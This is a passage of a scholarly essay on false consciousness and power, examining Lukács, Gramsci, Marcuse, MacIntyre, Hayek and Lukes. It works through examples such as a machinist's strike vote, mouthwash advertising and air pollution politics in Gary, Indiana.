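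Lukács makes it hard for anyone to object. He accuses moderate socialists of "opportunism", by which he means mistaking what workers happen to think for the consciousness of their class. He says that in a severe crisis opportunism becomes a "conscious deception", whether or not the people who preach it know they are deceiving anyone. A union leader who sincerely thought that a rising would get his members killed could not defend himself by citing his sincerity. Lukács also gives workers no choice, writing that the proletariat "cannot abdicate its mission" and that the only question is how much it will have to suffer first.

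The essay also presents workers' councils as a candidate for this role besides the party. Lukács says that every proletarian revolution has created such councils, and he takes their growth as a sign that workers are about to overcome their leaders' bourgeois outlook. Councils have the advantage that workers elect their members and can replace them. He does not say who is right if the councils and the party disagree. A year after he wrote the essay, sailors at the Russian naval base of Kronstadt demanded new elections to the soviets, and the Communist government crushed their revolt. Lenin, Rosa Luxemburg and Leon Trotsky had been arguing since 1904 about how far a party may act on behalf of the workers it claims to lead.

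### What Lukács later said of the book

Leading Communists condemned *History and Class Consciousness* soon after it appeared. Lukács wrote a reply in the mid-1920s but never published it, and it came out only in 1996, twenty-five years after his death. The English translation is *A Defence of History and Class Consciousness: Tailism and the Dialectic* (Lukács 2000). "Tailism" was Lenin's insult for socialists who trail behind the workers when they ought to lead them. Lukács was still defending leadership by the party when he wrote the reply.

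Lukács was much harsher in *Preface to the New Edition, 1967* (Lukács 1967). He had wanted a concept of class consciousness that mattered in practice and did not depend on opinion surveys, but had produced only an idea in the mind of a theorist. It would "indeed be a miracle", he wrote, if imputed consciousness ever turned into revolutionary action. He also regretted borrowing from Hegel the idea that the proletariat, by coming to know itself, would become both the maker of history and the thing that history is about, which he called an attempt to "out-Hegel Hegel". He attributed some of this to the mood of the time, when he and his friends expected revolution to sweep Europe at any moment. After 1924 the Communist International itself described capitalism as relatively stable.

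Lukács's objections of 1967 call for some caution, because he admits in the same preface that an earlier self-criticism was insincere. In 1929 he recanted some political theses that he still believed, because expulsion from the party would have kept him out of the fight against fascism. But he gives reasons for the 1967 objections, and the objections seem fair, if limited.

In 1967 Lukács was troubled that he had not explained how the right consciousness would get from the theorist to the workers. He said that he had meant the same as Lenin, who held that socialist consciousness comes to workers from outside their economic struggles, but he thought Lenin's account was better because Lenin had studied a real movement. He did not ask how anyone could tell that this consciousness was the right one. He also stood by his old definition of orthodox Marxism as a method, to which a Marxist could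 remain loyal even if research refuted every one of Marx's theses. Someone with such a method may still learn a great deal, but needs more than the method to justify telling a worker that she is mistaken about her wages.

### Hegemony and civil society

Gramsci was leading the Italian Communist Party when Mussolini's police arrested him in November 1926. Between 1929 and 1935 he filled about three thousand pages of notebooks. The prison authorities read them, and he never prepared them for publication. The standard English version is *Selections from Prison Notebooks* (Gramsci 2020).

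Gramsci explained the failures of revolution in the West by comparing them with trench warfare. In the First World War, a bombardment would sometimes seem to have destroyed the enemy's whole defensive system, but the advancing attackers would find that it had destroyed only the outer perimeter and that the line behind was still effective. Gramsci thought economic crises had the same limited effect in advanced countries. Behind the government stood what he called civil society, the organisations usually thought of as private, such as churches, newspapers and clubs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains, he thought Russia had a strong state and a weak civil society, so revolutionaries there could win by seizing the state. In the West they would have to win over civil society first, which would be slow.

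Hegemony is Gramsci's term for rule that rests on the consent of the ruled as well as on force. The dominant group leads through civil society, and the state keeps its police and courts for people who do not consent and for times when consent breaks down. Gramsci is inconsistent about this division, separating civil society from the state in some notes and saying in another that they are really the same thing.

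Russian Marxists had used "hegemony" for the workers' leadership of their allies, and Gramsci wanted workers to achieve it in the West. In this sense, a class can have hegemony over people who are right to follow it, so hegemony need not involve deception. A critic who claims that hegemony produces false consciousness must also argue that the leadership harms the followers and that they fail to see it.

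Rosen was puzzled about why people who lose out would accept their rulers' ideas. Gramsci gives two reasons. One is the prestige that the dominant group enjoys because of its position in production. People who can run a steelworks look competent, and others trust them on matters that have little to do with steel. The other is that the leading group makes real concessions. It has to take account of the interests of the groups it leads and give up some immediate advantages, though never its decisive role in the economy. A manufacturer might agree to pensions and shorter hours but would not hand over the factory.

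### Organic intellectuals

Baumann complained that Marx and Engels never properly explained how factory owners get their ideas into other people's heads. Gramsci's theory of intellectuals fills part of this gap by identifying who spreads those ideas.

Gramsci defines intellectuals by their job, since everybody thinks. Most people fry an egg now and then, he remarks, but nobody concludes that they are all cooks. An intellectual is someone who organises and instructs others, which includes engineers and managers as well as professors. A rising class creates its own "organic" intellectuals, such as the technicians, economists and lawyers whom industrialists need. Industrialists also need to win over the clergy and scholars, who were there before them and consider themselves independent. Gramsci's favourite example of these older intellectuals is Benedetto Croce, the leading Italian philosopher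 of the time, who felt close to Plato and Aristotle but did not hide his links with the heads of Fiat and the chemical company Montecatini.

Peasants have no such helpers. Many priests and lawyers come from peasant families, but Gramsci says they generally stop belonging to the peasantry once they are educated.

A historian could test parts of this by finding out who appointed the teachers in a district, what the priest said about a land reform and how the parish then voted. Even a strong correlation between what priests said and how their parishes voted would leave some doubt about the priests' influence, because they might have been repeating what their parishioners already thought.

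### Common sense and contradictory consciousness

Gramsci uses "common sense" to mean the jumble of beliefs that people take over unexamined from those around them, rather than sound judgment. One person's beliefs, he says, may combine leftovers from the Stone Age with principles of modern science, and their sources may be the local priest or an old woman who has inherited the lore of the witches. But common sense has a healthy core, which he calls good sense. His example is the expression "being philosophical about it". People who say this after a misfortune are partly recommending resignation, but they are also recommending that one stop and think before acting on impulse, which Gramsci approves of. He wants intellectuals to begin with what people already believe and make the sound part of it more coherent.

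Gramsci suspected that many workers in effect have two views of the world, which he calls a contradictory consciousness. One is implicit in what a worker does and unites him with the people he works beside. The other is the view he states in words, which he has inherited and never questioned. A group may act on its own view only occasionally, "in flashes", and in normal times sincerely believe that it follows the view it has borrowed from another group. Gramsci thinks this conflict helps explain people's passivity, because it can leave them unable to decide or act.

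Gramsci considers whether people whose words and actions conflict are merely deceiving themselves. He accepts that this might be true of a few individuals, but argues that when the conflict appears among great masses of people, it must reflect something about their position in society. This inference is hasty. Millions of people say they ought to exercise but don't, and they need not have got that belief from another class. A critic has to show where a particular stated view came from, and Gramsci's theory of intellectuals at least suggests where to look.

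Gramsci also noticed that a mistaken belief can help the people who hold it. Many socialists believed that history guaranteed their victory. Gramsci thought this was wrong, but he saw that it helped defeated workers keep going, since they could tell themselves their defeat was temporary. The belief became harmful once their leaders held it too, because leaders who think victory is certain see no need to work for it.

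Gramsci argues that Marxist theory cannot conflict with what workers spontaneously feel. The two differ in degree, he says, and it must be possible to pass from one to the other. His model was the factory movement in Turin, whose leaders, in his account, neither neglected nor despised the workers' own feelings. But he says they also educated those feelings and purged them of "extraneous contaminations", which requires somebody to decide what counts as contamination. Gramsci thought that new ideas have to reach the masses through an elite, at least at first. He also defended compulsion in the organisation of work, and objected only to the military form it had taken in Soviet Russia. He therefore gave leaders a role, as Lukács did, though his leaders have more to learn from the workers.

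Gramsci held leaders responsible for failing to persuade. Fascist writers complained that in elections an idiot's opinion counts as much as that of someone who devotes his life to the nation. Gramsci granted that voters usually get their opinions from small groups that work hard to spread them. But he concluded that if supposedly superior people have every material advantage and still cannot win a majority, they must be inept or must not represent the nation's interests. He suspected such critics of wanting to take away what little power ordinary people had.

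### Cultural and material readings of consent

Gramsci's notes mention both prestige and concessions, and his interpreters disagree about which matters more.

On the cultural reading, people consent because of what they believe. Joseph Femia, in *Gramsci's Political Thought* (1981), understands hegemony mainly as the spread of the ruling class's worldview until other people adopt it. In the weakest degree of hegemony he describes, which he finds in Italy after unification, the elites agree with one another and the masses stay out of politics. Perry Anderson's *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (1976) also treats consent as a matter of belief, but Anderson thinks Gramsci was wrong about its source. Anderson argues that parliament does more to produce consent than schools or churches do, because voters who see themselves as equal citizens governing their own country do not believe they have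 a ruling class. He adds that force backs this consent even when nobody uses it.

Adam Przeworski gives a material reading of consent in *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985). Future wages depend on investment, which comes out of profits, so workers have a reason to tolerate profits as long as they can expect some of the money to improve their living conditions within a reasonable time. Their consent depends on what they actually get. Mass delusion cannot last, because people compare ideology with their lives every day and would stop believing one that kept promising improvements that never came. Przeworski also argues that workers might rationally reject socialism even if it would eventually make them better off, because the transition could make them poorer for years.

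If Przeworski is right, many of the cases that troubled Lukács and Gramsci were not false consciousness. On his account, the German worker with an eight-hour day accepted capitalism because he was benefiting from it. Premise 2 then becomes doubtful, and premise 3 doesn't apply, because a fair estimate of his prospects explains his acceptance without appeal to schooling. James Scott later went further, doubting that subordinates consent nearly as often as they appear to.

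Looking at what happens when the gains stop should help to decide between the readings. Gramsci's passage on the trenches seems to favour the cultural reading, because he says the defenders keep their faith in themselves even among the ruins of an economic crisis. But these defenders are supporters of the existing order, so the passage does not show that unemployed workers go on consenting.

The material reading is convincing about wages, which workers can compare with last year's, but less convincing about alternatives that nobody has tried. Workers who are told all their lives that no other arrangement is possible cannot learn from their pay whether that is true, and their pay may be rising. Daily life can correct a mistaken belief that one is getting richer, but it does very little to correct what Leiter and Edwards call the Necessity Mistake, the belief that the present arrangement is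 unavoidable. Przeworski's own claim about the cost of moving to socialism is just as hard for a worker to check. His argument therefore rules out lasting delusions about whether workers are getting richer, but not the kind that Marx accused Malthus of spreading.

### A worker who votes against a strike

Suppose an engineering firm announces a pay cut and the union holds a ballot. One machinist votes against a strike. She says that strikes only hurt the people who go on them and that the firm surely pays what it can afford. A narrow majority votes to strike. On Monday she walks out with the others, and for three weeks she takes her turn on the picket line.

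She has expressed two preferences, one by voting and one by walking out. Anyone who discounts one of them has to explain why they discount that one and not the other.

Lukács would judge the machinist's vote and her belief that the firm pays what it can against what a worker in her position would want if she understood capitalism as a whole. He would see her vote as a mistake if the strike could have brought workers closer to taking power. He would take her belief as further evidence that she is mistaken, because she treats wages as something the market settles by itself. If she joins the strike only to get her old wage back, he could still find her mistaken, because she is fighting the effects of capitalism and ignoring their causes. Nothing she said or did would count against his verdict, though evidence about capitalism could, such as evidence that it is not heading for a final crisis.

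Gramsci would compare the worker's vote with what she did at the gate. Her reasons for the vote sound like things she might have read in the owner's newspaper, but her behaviour in those three weeks suggests a loyalty to her fellow workers that she has never put into words. He would treat this behaviour as evidence that her stated view is mistaken, and he would respond by talking to her about what she did and why. This is a real advantage over Lukács's approach because she can answer, and she may say that the strike taught her what she really thought.

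She may also say that there was no contradiction. Perhaps she thought the strike unwise but believed a minority should go along with the majority. She may not have wanted her neighbours to call her a scab. Or she may have expected hardly anyone to walk out, in which case, like the workers in Finlayson's account of the media, she was wrong about her colleagues but not about her employer. On Przeworski's reading, she would have been weighing costs and benefits throughout. She expected to lose more than she gained from a strike, but once it had begun, she stood to gain from its success. The only error he would look for is a miscalculation, which the firm's accounts might reveal.

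These explanations lead to different expectations. If she had only misjudged how many of her colleagues were ready to strike, telling her the number before the ballot should have changed her vote. If she was afraid of her neighbours, she would have been more likely to go in to work when nobody could see her. If Gramsci is right, she should find afterwards that her old reasons no longer convince her, and vote differently next time even without new information about the odds.

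The reverse case is harder for Gramsci. A second machinist votes for the strike and talks warmly about solidarity, then slips in to work through the back gate. If actions reveal what people really think, he believes in working, and solidarity was the borrowed view. Gramsci would surely have said that the man was frightened or needed the money. That may well be true, but then conduct does not settle by itself which view is a worker's own. Gramsci would be trusting the first machinist's actions but the second's words, each time choosing whichever favours the strike.

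## Marcuse on true and false needs

By the early 1960s many American workers owned a car, a television and a kitchen full of appliances. On Przeworski's reading of consent, they accepted capitalism because it was giving them what they wanted. Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis and settled in the United States, also thought they were getting what they wanted, but in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that the wants themselves were the problem. He thought business and government no longer had to rely mainly on fear, because they could shape what people needed and then supply it.

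### What makes a need false

Marcuse calls a need false if groups with an interest in repressing people have imposed it on them. He adds that false needs "perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice." He is describing both a need's origin and its effect, and he doesn't say whether either alone would make a need false. A boy might pick up a taste for fighting from his brothers, with no powerful group behind it. An employer might give her staff a taste for chess that does them no harm. It would be odd to call either taste a false need, so the definition is more plausible if it requires both the origin and the effect.

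"Repression" is a term from Freud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse* explains that Marcuse had distinguished two kinds in *Eros and Civilization* (1955). Basic repression is the restraint of drives that people need to live together. Surplus repression is the additional restraint that domination requires, such as the discipline of working far longer than one's own needs demand because the work makes somebody else rich.

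Marcuse's very broad examples of false needs include most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun, to consume as the advertisements suggest, and "to love and hate what others love and hate". He later adds the need for stupefying work that is no longer necessary, and the need for liberties he considers deceptive, such as free choice between brands.

Suppose a carmaker restyles its models every autumn so that last year's look shabby. A machinist who was content with his car now wants the new one and works overtime to pay for it. His want is probably as clear an example of a false need as one could find, because the firm created it and it keeps him at work and the firm in business.

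Marcuse argues that only vital needs have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. These are food, clothing and housing "at the attainable level of culture", which covers more than bare survival. In a country that can afford to heat every home, heating presumably counts. Other needs are not automatically false, but they have to meet the standard of the best development of all individuals that the available resources allow.

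Marcuse thinks this standard is objective, partly because resources are "calculable". We could estimate how many hours of work it would take to house everybody decently, but we couldn't judge from such an estimate whether an evening at the cinema does less for a person's development than an evening with Plato. In *Utopianism and Manicheism*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh calls the moral theory behind Marcuse's theory of revolution "somewhat tentative and inchoate", which seems fair on this point.

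### Happiness without freedom

Marcuse accepts that satisfying false needs can make people happy. He writes that people "find their soul in their automobile, hi-fi set, split-level home, kitchen equipment", and insists that this is no illusion. He considers the result a good way of life, much better than before. But he calls it "euphoria in unhappiness", meaning that people enjoy themselves in a condition they would want to escape if they could see it properly.

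Marcuse objects to this happiness for two reasons. Some of it depends on other people's misery, which would be a serious complaint even if the consumer understood his own interests perfectly. It also keeps the consumer from noticing what he is missing. Marcuse believed that automation could soon reduce necessary work to a marginal part of life. If he was right, the machinist on overtime is giving up years of free time for a succession of cars, and his pleasure in them keeps him from thinking about the lost time.

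Marcuse goes further here than Marx usually did. Marx's French peasants did not get what they wanted, whereas the machinist wants a new car and gets one. In Leiter's terms, Marcuse is alleging a mistake about ends, so he can't appeal to the machinist's own standard. If only beliefs can be false, as Leiter holds, "false need" has to mean a harmful need that others imposed.

Marcuse anticipates the objection that he overrates the mass media. He replies that people were conditioned long before television. He thinks they no longer feel much conflict between what they have and what they might have. If a worker and his boss enjoy the same programme, or a typist is as attractively made up as her employer's daughter, Marcuse takes this as a sign of how far the ruled now share the needs that keep the system going.

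It could equally be a sign that typists can now afford make-up. Marcuse also says that when people reproduce these needs spontaneously, this "only testifies to the efficacy of the controls". If so, people's wants are evidence for his theory whether or not advertising caused them. Marcuse thinks the conditioning began before the media and extends to everything, which leaves nobody unconditioned to compare the machinist with. That makes it very hard to check what the machinist would otherwise have wanted, as premise 3 requires.

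### Marcuse's circle

Marcuse then asks who has the authority to decide which needs are true. He answers that individuals must decide for themselves, "but only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. As long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer is not their own. He also insists that no tribunal may decide for them.

Together, these claims imply that nobody can yet say which needs are true and which are false. People can't judge their needs until they are free, and they won't become free until they see that they are unfree. But the satisfactions that their false needs bring prevent them from seeing it. Marcuse himself asks how people who have been dominated so effectively could create the conditions of freedom by themselves, and he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

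The circle doesn't prove that there are no false needs. There may well be a fact about which of his wants the machinist would keep under better conditions, even if nobody is yet entitled to judge which ones. But Marcuse makes that kind of judgment himself. A few paragraphs before he denies any tribunal the right to do so, he tells his readers that most of the prevailing needs to relax and have fun are false.

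Marcuse also makes the circle harder to escape than it has to be, because he writes as if people are either free to answer or not. Someone who is partly free could give up one false need, see a little more clearly, and then question another. A year later, Marcuse suggested something like this when he wrote of breaking through false consciousness at "an infinitesimally small spot" and then enlarging such spots.

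### Educational dictatorship

An obvious way out of the circle is for people who already know the truth to take power and educate everybody else. Marcuse considers this idea in the second chapter of *One-Dimensional Man*, while discussing the Soviet Union. He attributes it to theorists "from Plato to Rousseau" and calls it "easily ridiculed but hard to refute".

Marcuse admires the idea of educational dictatorship for its honesty. Its defenders admit that people who are poor, exhausted and uneducated cannot determine their own lives, whereas liberals pretend that people can be free in such conditions. If people have learned to be content as slaves, he says, their liberation will seem to come "from without and from above".

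But Marcuse thinks educational dictatorship fails on an old question: who educates the educators, and how can they prove that they know what is good? Writing during the nuclear arms race, he says the only possible excuse for it, a weak one, is that its risks may be no worse than those existing societies already run. He then sides with Marx's principle that workers must free themselves. Slaves "must be free for their liberation before they can become free", so a revolution must be made by people who already think and act freely. This is a good reason to reject the dictatorship, but it returns Marcuse to the circle in which people must already be free in order to become free.

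### "Repressive Tolerance"

Marcuse went further in *Repressive Tolerance* (1965). He starts from Mill, who defended free discussion as a way to find the truth, but only for those "in the maturity of their faculties". Marcuse argues that most people in a modern democracy no longer meet this condition, because they repeat their masters' opinions as their own. Giving every view an equal hearing then favours established views. If a magazine prints a favourable and an unfavourable report on the FBI side by side, he expects the favourable one to win, because readers already think well of the FBI.

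Marcuse concludes that society should tolerate movements from the left but withdraw freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promote aggression, armament, or racial and religious discrimination. He would also withdraw these freedoms from people who oppose extending public services, social security or medical care. He adds that universities and schools might need "new and rigid restrictions" on what they teach. He calls this censorship, even censorship in advance.

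His strongest example is the Nazis. If German democrats had silenced the future leaders at the start of their campaign, he says, the world might have avoided Auschwitz and a world war. That may be true, but one doesn't need a theory of false needs to believe it. A liberal who trusts ordinary people's judgment could want to ban a party that is planning to abolish elections. The example also doesn't justify silencing someone who thinks public medical care costs too much.

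Marcuse says everybody who has learned to think rationally and autonomously is qualified to decide. He calls this "the democratic educational dictatorship of free men" and admits that in an indoctrinated society free people would be "a small number indeed".

Marcuse repeatedly qualifies his proposal in the essay. He says that no existing government would put it into practice. He would exempt art, science, private religion and academic discussion, though exempting academic discussion is hard to reconcile with restricting what universities teach. He grants that democratic tolerance, despite its faults, is always more humane than a regime that sacrifices living people for future ones. In a postscript of 1968 he says that the alternative to the present system is a struggle for real democracy, not the dictatorship of an elite. He also concedes that he has begged the question, since his unequal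 tolerance presupposes the social change it is supposed to bring about. Yet in the same postscript he remarks that giving intellectuals political privileges might be no worse than government by politicians, generals and businessmen, and he cites Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes.

The proposal depends on distinguishing progressive movements from regressive ones, which Marcuse thought could be done rationally, on the evidence. He cited the Chinese Revolution as an example of violence from below that had brought more freedom and justice. He published this a few years after the Great Leap Forward famine, in which the government that revolution produced had let tens of millions of people die.

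### MacIntyre's question

*Herbert Marcuse* (1970), a short polemic by Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher and former Marxist, asks how Marcuse acquired the right to say what other people's true needs are. MacIntyre had made much of the case the year before in an article for The New York Review of Books. On Marcuse's theory, he wrote, the majority can't express their true needs because they can't feel them, so a minority that includes Marcuse has to express those needs for them.

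The question is partly how Marcuse could know which needs are false. If the system has shaped everybody's mind, it has shaped his too, and his list of false needs deserves no more trust than the machinist's wish for a car. If some people have escaped, Marcuse may be one of them, but so may many machinists, and it would make sense to ask them. MacIntyre believed that many people had escaped. He describes most people in advanced societies as often confused and unhappy, but also as often hopeful, critical and able to see real chances of freedom. *Ideology and Practical Rationality*, a study of the dispute, finds that he agreed with Marcuse that the old Marxist hope in the proletariat was dead, but denied that ideology holds people captive without escape. Lukes also later remarked that power never actually produces one-dimensional people.

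MacIntyre also rejects Marcuse's claim that the purpose of tolerance is truth. He says its purpose is rationality, by which he means stating one's beliefs so that others can see what would count against them, and then listening to the criticism. A rational person with many false beliefs can correct them, whereas someone who is right by luck will probably go wrong later. Censors therefore damage their own thinking first. MacIntyre's evidence is Soviet Marxism, which he thinks withered because the state protected it from refutation.

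This is probably the best argument in the exchange. It holds even if Marcuse was right about the majority, because it concerns what censorship would do to the censors.

MacIntyre is less fair when he treats Marcuse as a straightforward advocate of minority rule, since Marcuse says no tribunal may decide for other people. MacIntyre also claims that hardly anyone on the left had defended a dictatorship by a minority before Marcuse, but Lukács came close forty years earlier when he entrusted the Communist Party with a consciousness that workers did not yet have.

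### Wants that people learn from others

A different objection comes from an argument about economics. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they then satisfy. The Mises Institute's *Galbraith Was Right About Advertising* quotes his central claim that if a person's wants are urgent, "they must be original with himself". Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If he had no part in the demons' arrival, it would make sense to find him the shirts. But if he had bred them himself, and every shirt stirred them up further, he might wonder whether to get rid of some demons instead of acquiring more goods.

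Friedrich Hayek, a free-market economist, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He thinks our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels, for example, before they existed. Hayek says his own taste for Jane Austen is not original with him, and that schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry. He argues that if only original wants mattered, literature and music would be nearly worthless.

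This is decisive against the claim that a want is unimportant because other people instilled it, but Marcuse doesn't quite make that claim. He agrees that human needs beyond the biological level have always depended on society, and he objects to the ones that serve somebody's interest in repression. But he also says that false needs remain what they were from the beginning, however fully a person comes to identify with them. Here he does judge needs by their origin, and Hayek's examples count against him, because a schoolboy who learned poetry only to escape a beating may love it at forty.

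Hayek also denies that producers determine what people want. Each firm tries to, but so do its rivals, and consumers learn from their neighbours as well as from advertisements. He concedes that if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

Competition protects the machinist from any one carmaker, but less well from a message that all the firms have reason to send. Each carmaker wants him to buy a different car, but none profits if he keeps his old one and goes home early. Holiday companies do advertise free time, but they also need him to earn enough to pay for the trip. So the firms could push him towards overtime without anybody planning it. Neither Hayek nor Marcuse answers the empirical question of whether they push hard enough to change how long people work.

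### Mouthwash and the violin

A defender of Marcuse can accept Hayek's point about literature and still ask whose interest was served by shaping a want, and whether the person would keep the want after learning how she came by it. The second question is also a partial reply to MacIntyre, because the person herself answers it.

Suppose a company runs advertisements in which a young woman loses her fiancé because nobody dares to tell her she has bad breath. A reader who had never worried about her own breath begins to buy mouthwash every week. The company created her worry in order to profit from selling the cure. Then she learns how the campaign worked, and her dentist tells her that brushing is enough. If she feels foolish and stops buying mouthwash, she has discounted the want herself, without needing a tribunal to judge it for her. If she keeps buying it because she likes the taste, there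 is little left to object to.

She might also find that she can't leave the house without it, although she now thinks the worry is silly and wishes it would go away. The want would then have persisted without her approval. So the question has to be whether she endorses the want once she is informed, not just whether she still has it.

The campaign may also have influenced everybody else. If her colleagues now expect minty breath, she has a good reason to buy mouthwash, whatever she thinks of the company. Telling her the truth won't change what she does, because she can't change her colleagues' expectations. To find out what she thinks of the whole arrangement, we would have to ask whether she would prefer that nobody had started using mouthwash.

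Suppose a woman's parents made her practise the violin from the age of five. She didn't choose it, and she often cried. At thirty she plays quartets every Sunday. Her parents shaped this want at least as thoroughly as any advertiser could, and her teacher made money from it. But her love of music passes on both counts. They were mostly trying to give her something good, and nobody's income depended on keeping her worse off. She has also always known how she came to play, and she still wants to.

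The two questions can have different answers. A mill owner might pay for a brass band to keep his workers away from union meetings. One of them falls in love with the cornet, learns years later why the owner bought the instruments, and keeps playing, now at union marches. The owner's motive was a good reason to question the man's desire to play. But like Enoch's kidnapped pianist, he has made the music his own, and it would be absurd to discount his desire when he has kept it after learning the motive.

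Marcuse could object that an indoctrinated person will endorse whatever she has learned to endorse. He says that consumer goods promote "a false consciousness which is immune against its falsehood". This is a problem for people whose upbringing shaped their standards as well as their tastes, such as the hungry wife in Enoch's example. But if informed endorsement never counts, we can never show that any want is genuine, including the desire for liberation that students learned from Marcuse.

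People would probably keep many of the needs Marcuse calls false even after learning whose interests those needs serve. A tired worker who is told that the network is selling his attention to advertisers may well say that he knew that and wants to watch the programme anyway. Wanting to relax after a long shift is reasonable. If something is wrong, it is more likely to be the length of the shift, and he may already want a shorter one.

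## Lukes' three dimensions of power

Marcuse thought that everybody's needs were conditioned, so he had no unconditioned group to compare his car buyers with. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), a very short book, the British social theorist Steven Lukes tried to make claims about the shaping of wants that research could support or refute. The second edition (Lukes 2005) reprints the original essay almost unchanged and adds two chapters in which he retracts part of it.

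Lukes was joining an argument among American social scientists about who runs the United States. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small circle at the top of the big corporations, the government and the armed forces made decisions, or failed to make them, with enormous consequences for everyone else. Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) had described something similar in a city of half a million people that he called Regional City. He found that a few men there controlled what public and private agencies spent on health and welfare, and kept down public discussion of anything they had not approved.

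### Who won in New Haven

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained in 1958 that neither Mills nor Hunter had examined a series of actual decisions. He wrote that to show a ruling elite exists, one must first say exactly who belongs to it. One must then take a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite and other groups wanted different things, and show that the elite regularly got its way.

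Dahl applied this method to New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he identified who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed other people's proposals and whose proposals had failed, then counted the successes and defeats. Different people won in different areas, so he found no single elite. He also thought that ordinary voters had indirect influence, because politicians anticipated the next election.

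Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view of power. On this view, conflict is open disagreement over a decision, and people's interests are the policy preferences they reveal by taking part in politics. Dahl's school became known as the pluralists, but Lukes points out that their method doesn't guarantee pluralist findings, since it would reveal an elite in a city where the same people won every time. However, the method can only count disputes that reach a decision.

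### Keeping issues off the agenda

In a 1962 article, and later in *Power and Poverty* (1970), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also have power if they can stop a threatening issue from coming to a decision. They borrowed a phrase from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who had written that "organization is the mobilization of bias". He meant that any set of political rules and customs lets some conflicts in and keeps others out. Bachrach and Baratz used the word "nondecision" for a decision that suppresses a challenge to the people in charge.

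Bachrach and Baratz studied Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders deflected the demands of black residents through certain appointments and task forces on poverty. Lukes finds the study superficial because it describes what particular leaders decided but neglects how the inactivity of leaders and the sheer weight of the city's institutions had long kept black residents from even trying to enter its politics.

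On this two-dimensional view, conflict can be covert as well as open, and interests include grievances that cannot get a hearing. The researcher still has to find a grievance, and if there is none, Bachrach and Baratz say, one must presume that people agree with the existing arrangements. They conceded that a political analyst could not tell whether everyone's acquiescence was genuine, and suggested that perhaps a philosopher could.

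### Power that prevents grievances

Lukes asks whether it is not "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power" to prevent people from having grievances at all, by shaping what they perceive, believe and want. People may then accept their position because they can't imagine an alternative, because they think it natural, or because they believe that God ordained it for their benefit. This is Lukes' third dimension of power. Conflict here is latent, meaning that people would disagree with the powerful if they became aware of their own interests, which may never happen.

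Dahl noticed this kind of power himself, but his method gave him no way to count it. He wrote that the patricians who ran New Haven in the early nineteenth century believed in their right to govern, and that the populace did too. He also wrote that leaders "shape preferences" and that schools had indoctrinated almost every adult to some degree.

In 1974 Lukes defined exercising power over people as affecting them in a way contrary to their interests, so what counts as power depends on what counts as an interest. He matches each view of power to a political outlook, "extremely crudely", as he admits. Suppose tenants live in damp houses and their landlord does nothing about it. A liberal, in Lukes' sense, identifies people's interests with the preferences they express in politics, and sees an exercise of power only if the tenants campaign for repairs and lose. A reformist also counts wants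 that the political system has hidden, such as the complaints the tenants make to each other on the stairs. A radical thinks the system may have produced people's wants. If the tenants never complain because they think all houses are damp, the radical asks what they would want if they were able to choose.

The labels are crude, since plenty of liberals have worried about where people's wants come from. Lukes accepts that values enter into all three views. He calls power an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people who use it will always dispute its proper use. Two observers could therefore agree about everything that happened in the damp houses and still disagree about whether the landlord had exercised power. But whether the tenants would have complained if he had behaved differently is a factual question that evidence can help answer.

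### What a critic has to show

The pluralists doubted that anyone could get such evidence. Nelson Polsby asked how a researcher could choose among the infinitely many things that don't happen. Raymond Wolfinger argued that if a theory of interests predicts that people in a certain position will protest, and they don't, a researcher can't tell from their silence whether somebody's power has stopped them or the theory is wrong.

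Lukes replies that even if we can't show that someone exercised power, it doesn't follow that nobody did. That is true, but it doesn't help a critic who says that somebody did. More usefully, he sets out what such a critic has to establish. Anyone who says that A exercised power over B, Dahl included, implies that B would otherwise have done something else, which Lukes calls the relevant counterfactual. Open conflict provides evidence for it. If the council wanted a road, the residents wanted a park and the council won, we can assume that the residents would otherwise have chosen the park. Where nobody disagreed, the critic needs other grounds for saying that people would have thought or acted differently, and also has to identify how the powerful prevented it.

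Both burdens fall on premise 3. They also partly answer Wolfinger, because if similar people protested where the power was absent, that is some evidence for the critic's theory, and if they stayed just as quiet, that is evidence against it.

Sometimes two powers have the same effect. Suppose the mill owner's newspaper and the local preacher both teach the workers to be content, and either would have been enough. The workers would still be content if only one were removed, so a test that removes one at a time would find that neither exercises power. Lukes says that both do, in an "operative" sense, though neither makes a difference to the result. To find out what the workers would otherwise have thought, one has to imagine removing both. This is logical, but it makes the claim harder to check, because there may be no real mill with neither an owner's newspaper nor a preacher.

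Lukes also wants to infer people's interests from what they choose when they are independent of the power in question. But people free of that power may still misunderstand their own situation.

### Smoke in Gary and East Chicago

Lukes' main example comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the make-up of the population fully explained the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring, equally polluted Indiana cities with similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

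When East Chicago acted on air pollution, it had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the city and made it prosperous. According to Crenson, US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up for a long time, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, the executives were agreeable. One activist recalled that they would say air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", but never did anything. He thought a fight would have got something done. The threat of state or federal action eventually brought the issue forward, and even then US Steel influenced the content of the new law without taking any action on it.

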